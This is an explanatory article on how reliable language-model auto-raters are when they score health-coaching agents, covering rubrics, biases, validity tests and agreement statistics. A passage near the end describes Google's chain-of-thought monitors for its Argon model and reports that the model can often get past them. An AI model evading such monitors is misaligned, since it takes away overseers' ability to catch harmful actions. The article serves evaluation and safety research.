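# Reliability of auto-raters for evaluating aligned language model agents

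## What an auto-rater is and what makes it reliable

An auto-rater is a language model that scores the output of another AI system in place of a person. Many researchers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A developer gives the model some text, the criteria for judging it and a format for the answer. The model returns a number, a choice between two texts, or a yes or no, often with a written explanation. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a chatbot, to monitor products and to train the next version. It is hard to determine how reliable the scores are, because "reliable" covers several properties and an auto-rater can have some of them without the others.

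Auto-raters replaced metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives the example of a summary that puts the Apollo 11 landing on Mars and still outscores a correct paraphrase. In *SleepCoT* (2024), the older metrics barely distinguished one model's sleep advice from another's, so the researchers had GPT-4o score it. Human raters can handle paraphrase but are slow and expensive, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using strong language models in their place. The paper named the method and made the first systematic comparison of its judgments with human ones.

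### One reply, rated three ways

An agent is a language model system that acts over several steps by conversing, calling tools (other programs, such as a database search) or both. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists coaching among the domains of conversational agents, where evaluators also have to assess the quality of the interaction. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example, Google's Fitbit Insights explorer, which took a user's question about sleep or exercise, identified the relevant data and dates, ran the analysis and put the result into words.

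An invented and simpler agent will do for illustration. It coaches people on sleep. A user asks why she has felt so tired this week, and the agent fetches seven nights of data from her wrist tracker and writes:

> You averaged 6 hours 10 minutes a night this week, 55 minutes below your monthly average, and your bedtime ranged from 10:40 pm to 1:15 am. The later nights could be part of why you feel tired. You could try turning the lights out by 11 pm for the next five nights, and then we can compare.

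Call this reply A. A *pointwise rating* is a score for one output on its own. The rater usually applies written criteria, called a *rubric*. For example, human raters in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) had a five-point scale for clarity, where 5 means all the important sleep data is clear, 4 means most of it is, and 3 means about half is. An auto-rater using that scale could reasonably give reply A a 4, because the agent left out that the tracker also recorded an unusual amount of time awake in the night.

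In practice, auto-raters need more context than a rating scale. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024) prompts the model to act as an expert rating another expert's health suggestions, and gives it definitions, criteria, the user's data and the text to be rated. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), auto-raters scored coaching plans from 1 to 5 on twelve dimensions. They were given the participant's measurements and told to evaluate substance and ignore length. The method is attractive because it can cover more material than human experts can. In the 2026 study, auto-raters covered 2,613 pairs of plans, while human experts covered 49 cases.

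A *pairwise rating* is a choice of the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. Suppose another version of the agent answers the same question with reply B, which is three times as long. This version opens with sympathy and gives all the figures, including the time awake. It then states that "your afternoon coffee is keeping you up", although the tracker has no record of coffee, and ends with six general tips. The auto-rater receives the question and both replies and returns A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences between two answers, but that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten versions of the sleep coach make 45 pairs.

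The rubric can also consist of yes/no criteria. Four that would suit the sleep coach, with plausible answers:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches the tracker's data | yes | yes |
| Possible causes appear as possibilities, not as facts | yes | no |
| All the important sleep data is clear | no | yes |
| There is one specific step for the coming days | yes | no |

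Different formats can favour different replies. B scores higher on the clarity scale, 5 to 4, while A scores higher on the yes/no rubric, 3 to 2. The pairwise verdict depends on how the auto-rater weighs an invented cause against a missing figure, and the developer hasn't chosen that weighting unless the prompt specifies it. Adding up pointwise scores also involves weighting, but the weights are easier to see. For example, the health-age study computed its overall score once with equal weights for its four groups of dimensions and once with 35% of the weight on the group that concerns changes in behaviour.

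### Aligned agents and shared tastes

Calling an agent "aligned" describes how it was trained and doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Developers start with a model that can continue any text, then tune it on human preferences and written principles. *Preference data* are records of which of two outputs people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these records to make the model produce more of the kind of text people preferred. They apply written principles through methods such as Constitutional AI, in which, as Rudd and colleagues summarise it, the model critiques its own responses against those principles. For the sleep coach, the preference data might be ten thousand pairs of replies with a vote on each pair, and one principle might forbid diagnosis.

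The auto-rater has usually had the same kind of training as the agent. Zheng and colleagues count this as an advantage because models trained with RLHF already reflect human preferences to a large extent, which is why they can stand in for human raters. But the two can also share biases. If the people who produced the preference data tended to vote for confident, neatly formatted prose, the agent will write such prose and the auto-rater will give it high scores, whether or not it helps the user. A high score is then weak evidence that the reply is good.

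Some results in the same paper are consistent with this. Tuning LLaMA-7B, a small base model, on about 3,000 conversations selected for quality raised its GPT-4 score on MT-bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The tuning taught the model a style that GPT-4 scores highly, but little else that MMLU could detect. People seem to like roughly the same style, so the higher GPT-4 score is not necessarily an error. The paper is inconclusive on whether models favour their own answers.

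In a later study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three auto-raters and three people scored the same analyses of European human rights cases. The auto-raters agreed with one another far more than the people did, which the researchers attributed to "a shared model pattern" rather than a better grasp of human judgment. Yet both groups ranked the three experimental settings in the same order. If the auto-raters did share a bias, it distorted individual scores without changing the ranking. The study is small, though, and a shared bias might change the ranking when two versions of an agent are similar in quality.

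### Four questions inside one word

A developer who calls an auto-rater reliable may mean that it gives the same result when repeated, that it agrees with people, that it is unbiased, or that it measures the right thing. Other researchers define reliability differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also has four components, but two of them are whether several auto-raters make independent errors and whether outsiders can audit the procedure. Its "judgment validity" is accuracy and correlation against reference labels, which is closer to agreement than to measuring the right thing. It is therefore useful to check what an author computed before accepting a claim of reliability.

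A reliable auto-rater gives similar scores when it rates the same reply again. If a developer submits one reply five times and gets 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5, the scatter is *noise*: error that varies from run to run or item to item and averages out. If the random error in one score has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the error in an average over 400 replies has a standard deviation of 0.7/√400, or 0.035 points. This hardly matters for the agent's average, but the larger error in single scores matters a good deal if the developer wants to block individual bad replies before users receive them.

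**Does it agree with people?** The developer compares the auto-rater's scores with a *human reference*, the ratings of users, experts or paid raters. In the first round of MT-bench questions, Zheng and colleagues found that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 and human experts picked the same answer in 85% of cases, against 81% for two humans. With ties included, and GPT-4's contradictory verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66%, against 63% between humans. Guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them, so researchers also use measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. The choice of people matters as well. A sleep physician would mark reply B down for the coffee, while a tired user might well prefer it for the sympathy.

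**Bias** is error that consistently raises or lowers the scores of a certain kind of output, so it does not average out over many ratings. For example, an auto-rater might add half a point to every long reply. This does not affect the comparison between the two versions of the sleep coach if their replies are the same length, but it may determine which version scores higher if only one writes long replies.

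An auto-rater can give the same verdict every time without judging the quality of the replies. A model that always picks the first reply would do this, and its verdicts would carry no information about the replies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found milder versions of this bias. They showed auto-raters pairs of answers in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. One position won about 69% of the time with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, and about 62% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet both models scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, which measures how well a rater agrees with itself on repeated runs. All runs used the setting that makes a model's output least random, so the high repeatability is unsurprising.

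**Validity** is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows the social sciences in assigning random error to reliability and systematic error to validity, which makes bias one form of invalidity. It is still useful to ask about bias and validity separately, because they are tested differently. To test for bias, one changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the replies, and checks whether the verdict changes. But an auto-rater that hardly ever changes its verdict, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares to a thermometer welded to one reading, would do well on such tests even if its scores did not measure quality.

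They therefore also tested whether verdicts change when they should, using the question of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits, such as a change of format or word order, did not affect the correct verdict. Others changed it, for example by widening the population the claim covered or deleting a "may". Three people who did not know which sentence had been edited judged whether the claim had actually become broader or stronger. Across seven auto-raters, the verdict correctly stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits. It changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, and for only 21% of those that deleted a hedge.

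That last number matters for the sleep coach. If "could be part of why you feel tired" were changed to "is why you feel tired", the right answer to the second criterion in the rubric above would change from yes to no. An auto-rater that performed as these did would miss the change about four times in five. The rate may well differ for coaching replies, which are not scientific claims, but the edit is of the same kind, and a test for length or order effects would not reveal the problem.

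Sometimes an auto-rater gives wrong results because of the question it was asked, not because of the model. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count the falsehoods asserted by agents working together. The auto-rater was instead asked to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents that correctly reported a teammate's mistake, because they had to mention the mistake to report it. Such reports were more common under one of the conditions being compared, so the error biased the comparison rather than just adding noise. Labels from three other capable models gave the same result under the same scoring rule, so a stronger auto-rater would not have helped.

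### Scores that measure and scores that train

How serious any of these failures is depends on how the score is used. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish between using auto-raters to evaluate models and using them to improve models or produce data. In evaluation, a person reads the score and uses it to make a decision. In the other uses, the score shapes the agent itself, as a reward during training or as a filter on its training examples.

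Suppose an auto-rater adds 0.3 points to any reply that opens with reassurance, and a sleep-coaching agent opens half its replies that way. The agent's average score is then 0.15 points too high, and a team can estimate this excess by comparing a sample of the scores with human ratings, then subtract it. If the team trains the agent on the scores, reassuring openings become more frequent because they raise the score. Once every reply has one, the average has risen by another 0.15 points without any improvement in the coaching, and the old correction is too small because it was estimated when only half the replies opened with reassurance. Insensitivity in an auto-rater causes similar harm that is harder to notice. If the score does not fall when a reply drops a hedge, training does not discourage the agent from sounding certain.

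The line between measuring an agent with an auto-rater and optimising it against one is not sharp. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript moved from manually grading its agent to using auto-raters, with criteria from the product team and periodic checks against human ratings, and runs one set of tests for quality and another to catch things that have stopped working. Descript's tests are measurement, but Anthropic also recommends such tests as a source of metrics that researchers can optimise against. A team that repeatedly ships whichever version scores higher is manually optimising the agent against those scores.

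## How auto-raters are built and used on deployed agents

To rate the sleep coach every week, a team must choose questions to ask the coach, write a rubric, pick and instruct a model, run and combine the ratings, and decide which replies a person should read. Later steps tend not to correct early mistakes, as with the auto-rater that counted correctly reported errors as falsehoods.

The Fitbit Insights explorer is a good running example because Winslow and colleagues describe nearly all of these steps. Google offered the agent to paying Fitbit users in the United States from October 2024 to February 2025, and about 13,300 people tried it. The team then built a larger version, Ask Coach, which remembers earlier conversations and can write code to analyse a user's data. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) have since set out a general framework, in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation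 of AI in Health*, for testing health AI from the first version of a model to public use. All but two of them work for Google, and the paper contains no new measurements, so it is evidence of what Google recommends, not whether it works.

### Choosing what to test

The Fitbit team expected people to use the agent to ask about their own data ("Should I start going to bed earlier?"), find habits to change ("How can I improve my sleep?"), and ask general questions ("How does sleep tracking work?"). The team then collected 385 questions across these uses and labelled each with the data it required and whether the answer should be personal.

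Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call such a use a critical user journey, a term from user research, and attach a main risk to each one. When someone checks symptoms, the main risk is to safety, because the reply may leave out a sign that calls for urgent care. When a clinician has a model summarise notes, the main risk is to accuracy. A random sample of user questions is therefore not enough for the sleep coach. A user who snores heavily and falls asleep at her desk may need a doctor, but few such cases will turn up by chance, so a team that wants to know how the coach handles them has to add them on purpose.

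Test questions also go out of date. After the first release, the Fitbit team used real queries to build a second set of 415 questions with much more varied wording. The ratio of different words to total words, one measure of variety, was 0.22 in the first set, below the team's target of 0.30, and 0.54 in the second. Real users also asked about things the designers hadn't planned for, such as types of Fitbit data that the agent could not read.

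A third set contained 19,490 adversarial queries. Some were open requests for hateful or dangerous content, and others looked innocent but could lead to a harmful reply. At two minutes a reply, one person would need about 650 hours to rate them all, and much of the reading would be unpleasant. Winslow and colleagues cite speed and the protection of human raters as reasons to use auto-raters here.

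### Writing the rubric

The Fitbit rubric has five headings: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues use three (accuracy, safety and usefulness) and explain why a single overall score is not enough. A reply can be accurate but unsafe, for example if it gives correct details that would help someone harm themselves. It can also be accurate and safe but too complicated for the user to act on.

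The Fitbit team wrote specific questions under each heading. The rater answers yes or no to "Are there any errors in factuality?" To rate harm, the rater assumes that the user believes the reply and acts on it, grades the resulting harm from none to severe, grades its likelihood, and combines the two grades into a verdict between innocuous and severely harmful. A rater following this procedure would probably judge reply B, which blamed the user's tiredness on coffee, to be mildly harmful because she would give up coffee for no reason. The verdict would be worse if her symptoms pointed to a sleep disorder and the reply led her to put off seeing a doctor.

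Instructions matter a great deal, at least for human raters. The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for any number of raters; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Raters with detailed guidelines, including definitions and examples of good and bad replies, reached a median of 0.75, while raters without them reached 0.05.

A further experiment compared kinds of training. Raters who had only the guidelines reached a median of 0.22, those who also got written training material 0.32, and those who practised with immediate feedback 0.80. The direction is believable, but the sizes deserve little weight because the analysis rested on 15 values and the difference between 0.32 and 0.80 was not statistically significant. The guidelines-only group also scored far below the 0.75 that raters with guidelines reached in the other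 comparison. Still, a question that trained adults read in different ways is a poor one to give to a model. The model's answers may be consistent, but they may reflect a reading that the team didn't choose.

### Scales, pairs and checklists

The team also has to decide whether to compare replies in pairs or rate each one individually. Pairwise ratings suit a choice between two versions of an agent. The Fitbit team used them to improve the length, tone and style of replies while it revised the agent's instructions. They are less suitable for monitoring a released product, because each user gets only one reply and there is nothing to compare it with. The Fitbit team rated replies individually to evaluate the finished system.

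The main options for such pointwise ratings are a graded scale, often called a Likert scale, and a checklist of yes/no criteria. At Google, Winslow and colleagues preferred yes/no questions wherever possible, while Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggested turning each dimension of quality into a single statement rated on a Likert scale.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025). The researchers started with a rubric for answers about metabolic health, which covers diabetes, heart disease and obesity. They split its graded scales and open-text questions into a much larger number of narrow yes/no criteria, which they called a Precise Boolean rubric. Experts, non-experts and an auto-rater then applied both versions.

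Raters agreed with each other significantly more when they used the yes/no version. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers and not from the raters or error. The long checklist took people too long to complete, so the team used Gemini to filter out irrelevant criteria, checking them one at a time against the user's question and the answer. The filtered checklist kept the gain in agreement and cut rating time by more than half, which also made it faster than the Likert version.

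The filter matched the majority vote of three medical experts about 77% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of selected criteria that were relevant with the share of relevant criteria that were selected, and a perfect score is 1. Agreement and average scores were still about the same as when the experts did the filtering, but a filtering error can change how two individual replies compare. In the four-item checklist for the sleep coach, reply A beat reply B by 3 to 2. If the filter wrongly dropped the criterion about unsupported causes, each reply would meet two of the remaining three and they would tie. Because the filter uses the answer as well as the question, it can also apply different checklists to two answers to the same question.

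The Fitbit team's own comparison of formats looks much weaker. Median agreement was 0.28 with yes/no answers and 0.21 with Likert scales, and the difference was not statistically significant. One way to reconcile the two results is that most of the benefit comes from asking many narrow questions, and little from the yes/no format itself. Suppose two raters' answers to one question correlate at only 0.3. If they answer ten such questions about the same quality and add up the answers, the Spearman–Brown formula from educational testing predicts that their totals will correlate at

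10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81.

The formula assumes that a rater's errors on different questions are unrelated. A rater who is strict about everything breaks that assumption, so the real gain would be smaller.

A rubric's scores should also fall when answers get worse, since raters can agree on scores that don't change with quality. Metwally and McDuff report a test of this in which a model answered health questions twice for each of 141 participants with confirmed metabolic conditions, drawn from a study of about 1,500 people. One prompt contained the participant's full data. The other left out the measurements most relevant to their condition and told the model not to use personal data. An auto-rater using the yes/no rubric consistently scored the full-data answers much higher. With the Likert rubric, the gap was small and inconsistent.

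This is good evidence that narrow criteria help an auto-rater notice missing personal data. It is weaker evidence that they help with subtler failures, because the second prompt more or less told the model to write a generic answer. The same criteria might not catch a coach that has the right data but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, takes the checklist further by writing a separate one for each conversation. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a good reply should avoid. A model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. A version for the sleep coach might look like this, with invented weights:

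| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches the tracker's data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All the important sleep data is clear | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| There is one specific step for the coming days | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The reply states a cause that the data does not support | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total out of 12 | | 8 | 3 |

Reply A scores 0.67 and reply B 0.25, a much wider gap than 3 to 2. The judgments about the replies have not changed, so the wider gap comes entirely from the weights.

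OpenAI also tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its judgments with physicians' on whether replies met 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. The grader reached an F1 of about 0.71, averaged over "met" and "not met", where random guessing would get about 0.5 at best. In most of the test's seven themes, it agreed with the physicians at least as well as the average physician agreed with the others. However, the comparison did not cover criteria specific to one conversation, which are most of the criteria in HealthBench. OpenAI still uses the benchmark, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on it.

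Checklists leave out whatever their writers did not think of. Metwally and McDuff concede that the finer gradations of a Likert scale are sometimes useful. Harm is a clear case, since a yes/no answer would put a skipped coffee and a missed emergency in the same category. Qualities of the reply as a whole are also hard to capture in a checklist. The Fitbit users complained about answers that were obvious or available elsewhere in the app. Such an answer can have correct figures, a suitable tone and a clear next step and still waste the user's time. A team could add "tells the user something new" to the list, but the auto-rater would then need information about what the user already knows.

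### The model and its prompt

Some criteria can be checked without a language model. The Fitbit team used ordinary programs to check readability and length. These programs use little compute and give the same result every time, but counting syllables and measuring sentence length doesn't show whether a sentence is true. The team used prompted auto-raters for harm, factuality, relevance, tone, personalisation and several other qualities.

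Each prompt had five parts: a description of the task, instructions, the possible answers with their definitions, a few worked examples, and markers for where the software should insert the material to be rated. For the criterion about causes, the sleep coach's auto-rater might get a sentence saying it is checking a coach's reply, an instruction to compare every stated cause with the tracker data, and definitions of "yes" and "no". The examples could be two replies with opposite labels that differ only in one phrase, "could be part of why you feel tired" in one and "is why you feel tired" in the other. Chen and colleagues found that auto-raters usually miss the removal of a hedge, so examples of this kind are worth trying, though the team would still have to test whether they help.

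The material inserted into the prompt matters as much as the prompt's wording. If the prompt contains the reply but not the seven nights of sleep data, the auto-rater cannot check whether the user averaged 6 hours 10 minutes. It can only judge whether the number is plausible, and a fabricated average usually would be. Medical claims raise the same problem. The clinicians who rated the Fitbit agent looked for support in guidelines from health organisations and found that many statements about general wellness had no corresponding guideline. An auto-rater needs a rule for such statements, or it will sometimes count the lack of a guideline as support and sometimes as opposition. The Fitbit rubric gave human raters a separate answer for them, "lack of statements".

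Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend using an auto-rater model that is separate from the system under test and preferably from a different model family, because models may favour their own kind of output. The earlier Fitbit evaluation used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate an agent that also ran on Gemini. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether self-preference inflated them, and a second auto-rater from another company would have been an easy check.

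Teams can train an auto-rater on expert ratings instead of just prompting a model. Winslow and colleagues suggest this for specialist tasks such as judging summaries of medical records, though for the Fitbit agent they relied largely on prompts with a few examples.

The prompt is the main part of a prompted auto-rater that a team can improve, but the team can also overfit it. If developers keep rewording the prompt until the auto-rater agrees with 200 human ratings, some of the agreement will come from quirks of those 200. Winslow and colleagues recommend splitting the human-rated replies in two, using one part to refine the prompt and saving the other to measure agreement at the end. They scored their own auto-raters with several measures, including F1 and Cohen's kappa.

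### Running the ratings before and after release

The 2026 framework divides an AI system's life into three phases: developing the general model, developing a product that uses it, and monitoring after release. In each phase it combines three methods. Multiple-choice exams test basic medical knowledge and need no judgment to mark, but the questions may have leaked into the model's training data. Auto-raters grade large numbers of free-text replies. Experts review fewer replies in more depth and also try to make the system fail, for instance by posing as a doctor or making an emotional plea to get advice the product should not give.

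For the sleep coach, the first phase might use an exam to check that the model knows how much sleep adults need. In the second, auto-raters would score its replies to the test questions after every change to its instructions. A small release would follow, perhaps with a trial in which the agent answers real queries without sending the answers to users. After the full release, the auto-raters would score live conversations, because users change how they ask questions as they get used to an agent, so the pre-release test set gradually stops resembling what they type.

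Tests with a single question and a single reply don't measure whether a coach knows when to ask for more information, which is an important skill. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes health tests that do. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, simulated users at first withhold clinical details, and an auto-rater judges whether the model asks the right questions before it gives advice. For example, a simulated user for the sleep coach might say only that she is tired, and mention a new medication if the coach asks what has changed recently. The coach fails if it goes straight to advice about bedtimes, even if the advice is good. The report's health tests also covered images, local health contexts and high-risk situations.

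The simulated user is another model that can make mistakes. If it mentions the medication without being asked, the coach passes without having asked about it, so somebody has to read a sample of the conversations to check that the simulated user kept to its role. OpenAI also uses simulated users, and its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists mental-health tests in which they behave adversarially.

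Scores from such tests are hard to interpret without a fixed point of comparison. Google says that Argon's responses on physical and mental health have improved. But the blogger thezvi, in his commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, objects that Google's report compares the model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy, not health. A team can avoid this problem by choosing the measure and the older version to compare against before it sees any results.

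Google also uses automated raters on Argon outside health, to watch for misuse and for harmful actions by the model itself. According to thezvi, the system combines fixed text patterns with prompted classifiers, which are in effect auto-raters that return a category. Other monitors check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can alert a dedicated response team. Google calls monitoring this reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It avoids training the model on the monitors' verdicts, because the model might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Argon can still often get past the monitors when it has a reason to, according to thezvi, although its performance on hard tasks suffers.

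Monitoring of this sort differs from measuring average quality because each verdict can trigger a response. Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. These error rates would be excellent for comparing two versions of a sleep coach, but in a monitor they mean that an alert is only a reason to look more closely, which someone then has to do.

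### Combining scores and sending cases to people

After a run, the team has to turn thousands of separate verdicts into a decision. The simplest method is to average everything, but this can hide the failures that matter most. If 5 replies in 1,000 are harmful, the coach passes 99.5% of its safety checks, and a slight improvement in tone could outweigh those five in an overall mean. The Fitbit team kept its headings separate and tracked harmful and severely harmful replies as their own category. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues reject universal cutoffs and advise clinicians and developers to agree on weights and passing thresholds for each phase, based on how risky the product is. Their paper gives no example thresholds, so a team that follows it still has to choose its own, which is the hardest part.

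Human raters judge the cases where the auto-rater is least trustworthy. Winslow and colleagues would use auto-raters for well-defined criteria and for checking that a new version hasn't broken something, and keep people for subjective or high-risk judgments. In their evaluation, 18 generalist raters judged helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, while 15 physicians and scientists judged safety and medical accuracy. Even the experts had to discuss some cases live before settling on an answer. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues remark that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30 to 40% or more, so sending a case to one clinician doesn't guarantee a correct label.

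The same paper proposes triage to save the experts' time. Several independent AI checks look at each reply, clear the low-risk ones automatically and pass doubtful or dangerous ones to clinicians. This works well if the checks are uncertain when they fail, but badly if they are confidently wrong, because then nobody sees the mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and triage sends 100 replies to clinicians, including 15 of the harmful ones. The clinicians find 15 problems and may conclude that the system works, even though the other five have gone through. If they also read 100 replies picked at random from the 900 that triage cleared, they have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the five. That chance is modest given that it doubles their reading, but without the random sample they have no chance of finding any. A team can also use the sample to correct its average scores.

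Users are the last source of information, and in the Fitbit case they found problems that the earlier tests had not. The team collected 383 survey responses, interviewed 30 people and had 20 keep diaries. Besides the obvious answers and the missing data types, users disliked that the agent forgot earlier conversations, and many did not know what to ask it. A rubric applied to one reply at a time can hardly detect these last two problems. In response, the team added a memory to Ask Coach, had it suggest follow-up questions, and added evaluation criteria for usefulness and the handling of personal data. The team did not test whether the replies that raters scored as helpful were the ones that satisfied users, and lists this as future work.

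## Choosing human ratings and measuring agreement with them

How well an auto-rater agrees with people depends partly on who they are. The sleep coach's users, sleep specialists and paid raters who apply the team's rubric all know different things, so an auto-rater can agree well with one group and badly with another.

### What users, experts and paid raters can judge

Users know whether advice fits their lives. "Lights out by 11 pm" may look sensible to a specialist, but it is useless to someone who works until midnight. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call usefulness the most complex and context-dependent of their three headings, because it depends on a person's experience, preferences and values. Users are worse at judging whether a medical claim is true. If the woman who received reply B drinks coffee in the afternoon, she may find its explanation convincing, even though the agent had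 no evidence for it. Users also choose whether to answer a survey, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

Experts can recognise a false claim or a missing warning, and they may also judge a reply by what it is supposed to achieve, which other people can overlook. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people rate a character's lines in a program that trains negotiators. Ratings of overall quality correlated most strongly with how interesting people found a line (0.66), followed by how well it fitted the conversation (0.57) and how natural it sounded (0.50). Two designers of such programs, interviewed separately, also wanted the lines to nudge the trainee towards the learning goal, which none of the six rating scales covered. Ratings of a sleep coach could have the same gap, since a reply can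 be pleasant to read without helping the user change a habit.

Paid raters can apply explicit criteria to many replies. With the tracker data in front of them, they can check every figure in reply A and see whether the agent stated a possible cause as a fact. But when a criterion requires medical knowledge, they have to guess, and when a team asks them whether a reply is helpful, they have to imagine the user's circumstances. So it makes sense to choose whose ratings to use as the reference separately for each criterion. A team might ask specialists whether warnings are missing and users whether the advice was helpful.

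### How disagreement limits the test

People in the same group also disagree. Google's 2026 framework puts the divergence between two physicians at 30–40% or more, but it gives no source, and it is unclear whether the figure is the share of ratings that differ or the size of the differences. The framework also notes that doctors varied markedly in diagnosing pneumonia, breast cancer and psychiatric illness long before they began rating AI.

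Suppose two physicians give different answers to a yes/no question on 35% of replies. If every reply has a correct answer and the physicians make independent errors at the same rate, each is right about 77% of the time, because 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65. An auto-rater that was always right would agree with each physician on only about 77% of replies, so a developer who required 90% agreement would reject it. Yet it would agree with each physician more often than the physicians agree with each other, which is on 65% of replies. This makes it less surprising that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on MT-bench more often than they agreed with each other.

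A larger panel makes a better reference. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three physicians is right about 87% of the time. Adding physicians doesn't help if they share a misconception or if the question has no correct answer. For example, if half the users want sympathy and the other half find it irritating, an average rating only hides the split. Some disagreement also comes from a vague rubric, which the team can fix. Developers should therefore measure how well people agree with each other before they test an auto-rater, and report that agreement alongside the auto-rater's results.

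### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose people label 200 of the sleep coach's replies, 180 as safe and 20 as unsafe. The auto-rater flags 8 of the safe replies and 8 of the unsafe ones.

| | People say safe | People say unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-rater says safe | 172 | 12 | 184 |
| Auto-rater says unsafe | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies for which the human and auto-rater labels match. Here, both labeled 172 replies safe and 8 unsafe, so raw agreement is (172 + 8) / 200 = 90%. However, the auto-rater missed 12 of the 20 unsafe replies, or 60%, and a program that called every reply safe would also reach 90% agreement.

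Cohen's kappa takes account of the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People label 90% of the replies safe, and the auto-rater labels 92% safe. By chance, both would label 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of replies safe and 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% unsafe, for a total chance agreement of 83.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39. The program that labels every reply safe gets a kappa of 0.

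Kappa is thus more informative than raw agreement when one label dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa only 0.59. But kappa also changes with how common each label is. Suppose the auto-rater in the table still catches 40% of unsafe replies and flags 4.4% of safe ones, but only 1% of replies are unsafe. Raw agreement rises to 95%, while kappa falls to 0.12. Kappa on a test set with many unsafe replies is therefore a poor guide to kappa in ordinary use.

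For a safety check, the share of unsafe replies caught and the share of safe replies wrongly flagged are more useful than raw agreement or kappa. Estimating the catch rate takes many unsafe replies. With 20, the 95% confidence interval around a catch rate of 40% runs from about 22% to 61%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side takes about 90 unsafe replies, or about 900 random replies if a tenth are unsafe. A team can save effort by deliberately adding unsafe replies, as long as it doesn't treat raw agreement or kappa on the enriched set as typical. The auto-rater's estimate of the share of unsafe replies is also wrong (8% here, compared with 10% from human ratings), but a team can correct it using a random sample with human labels.

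Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is a poor fit for ordered grades. Suppose people grade 100 replies and find 60 harmless, 30 mildly harmful and 10 severely harmful. Two auto-raters each agree with them on 70 replies and use the three grades exactly as often as the people do, so both have a kappa of 0.44. But the first auto-rater is never more than one grade off, whereas the second is two grades off on 10 replies, confusing harmless with severely harmful. Weighted kappa separates them by giving larger errors a larger penalty:

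weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

A common penalty is the square of the distance, so an error of one grade gets a penalty of 1 and an error of two grades gets a penalty of 4. The first auto-rater's average penalty is 0.30, the second's is 0.60, and the penalty expected by chance is 0.90. The auto-raters' weighted kappas are therefore 0.67 and 0.33.

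### Statistics for numerical scores

With scores from 1 to 5, exact matches matter less than whether the auto-rater gives higher scores to the replies that people score higher. Correlation measures this:

correlation = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

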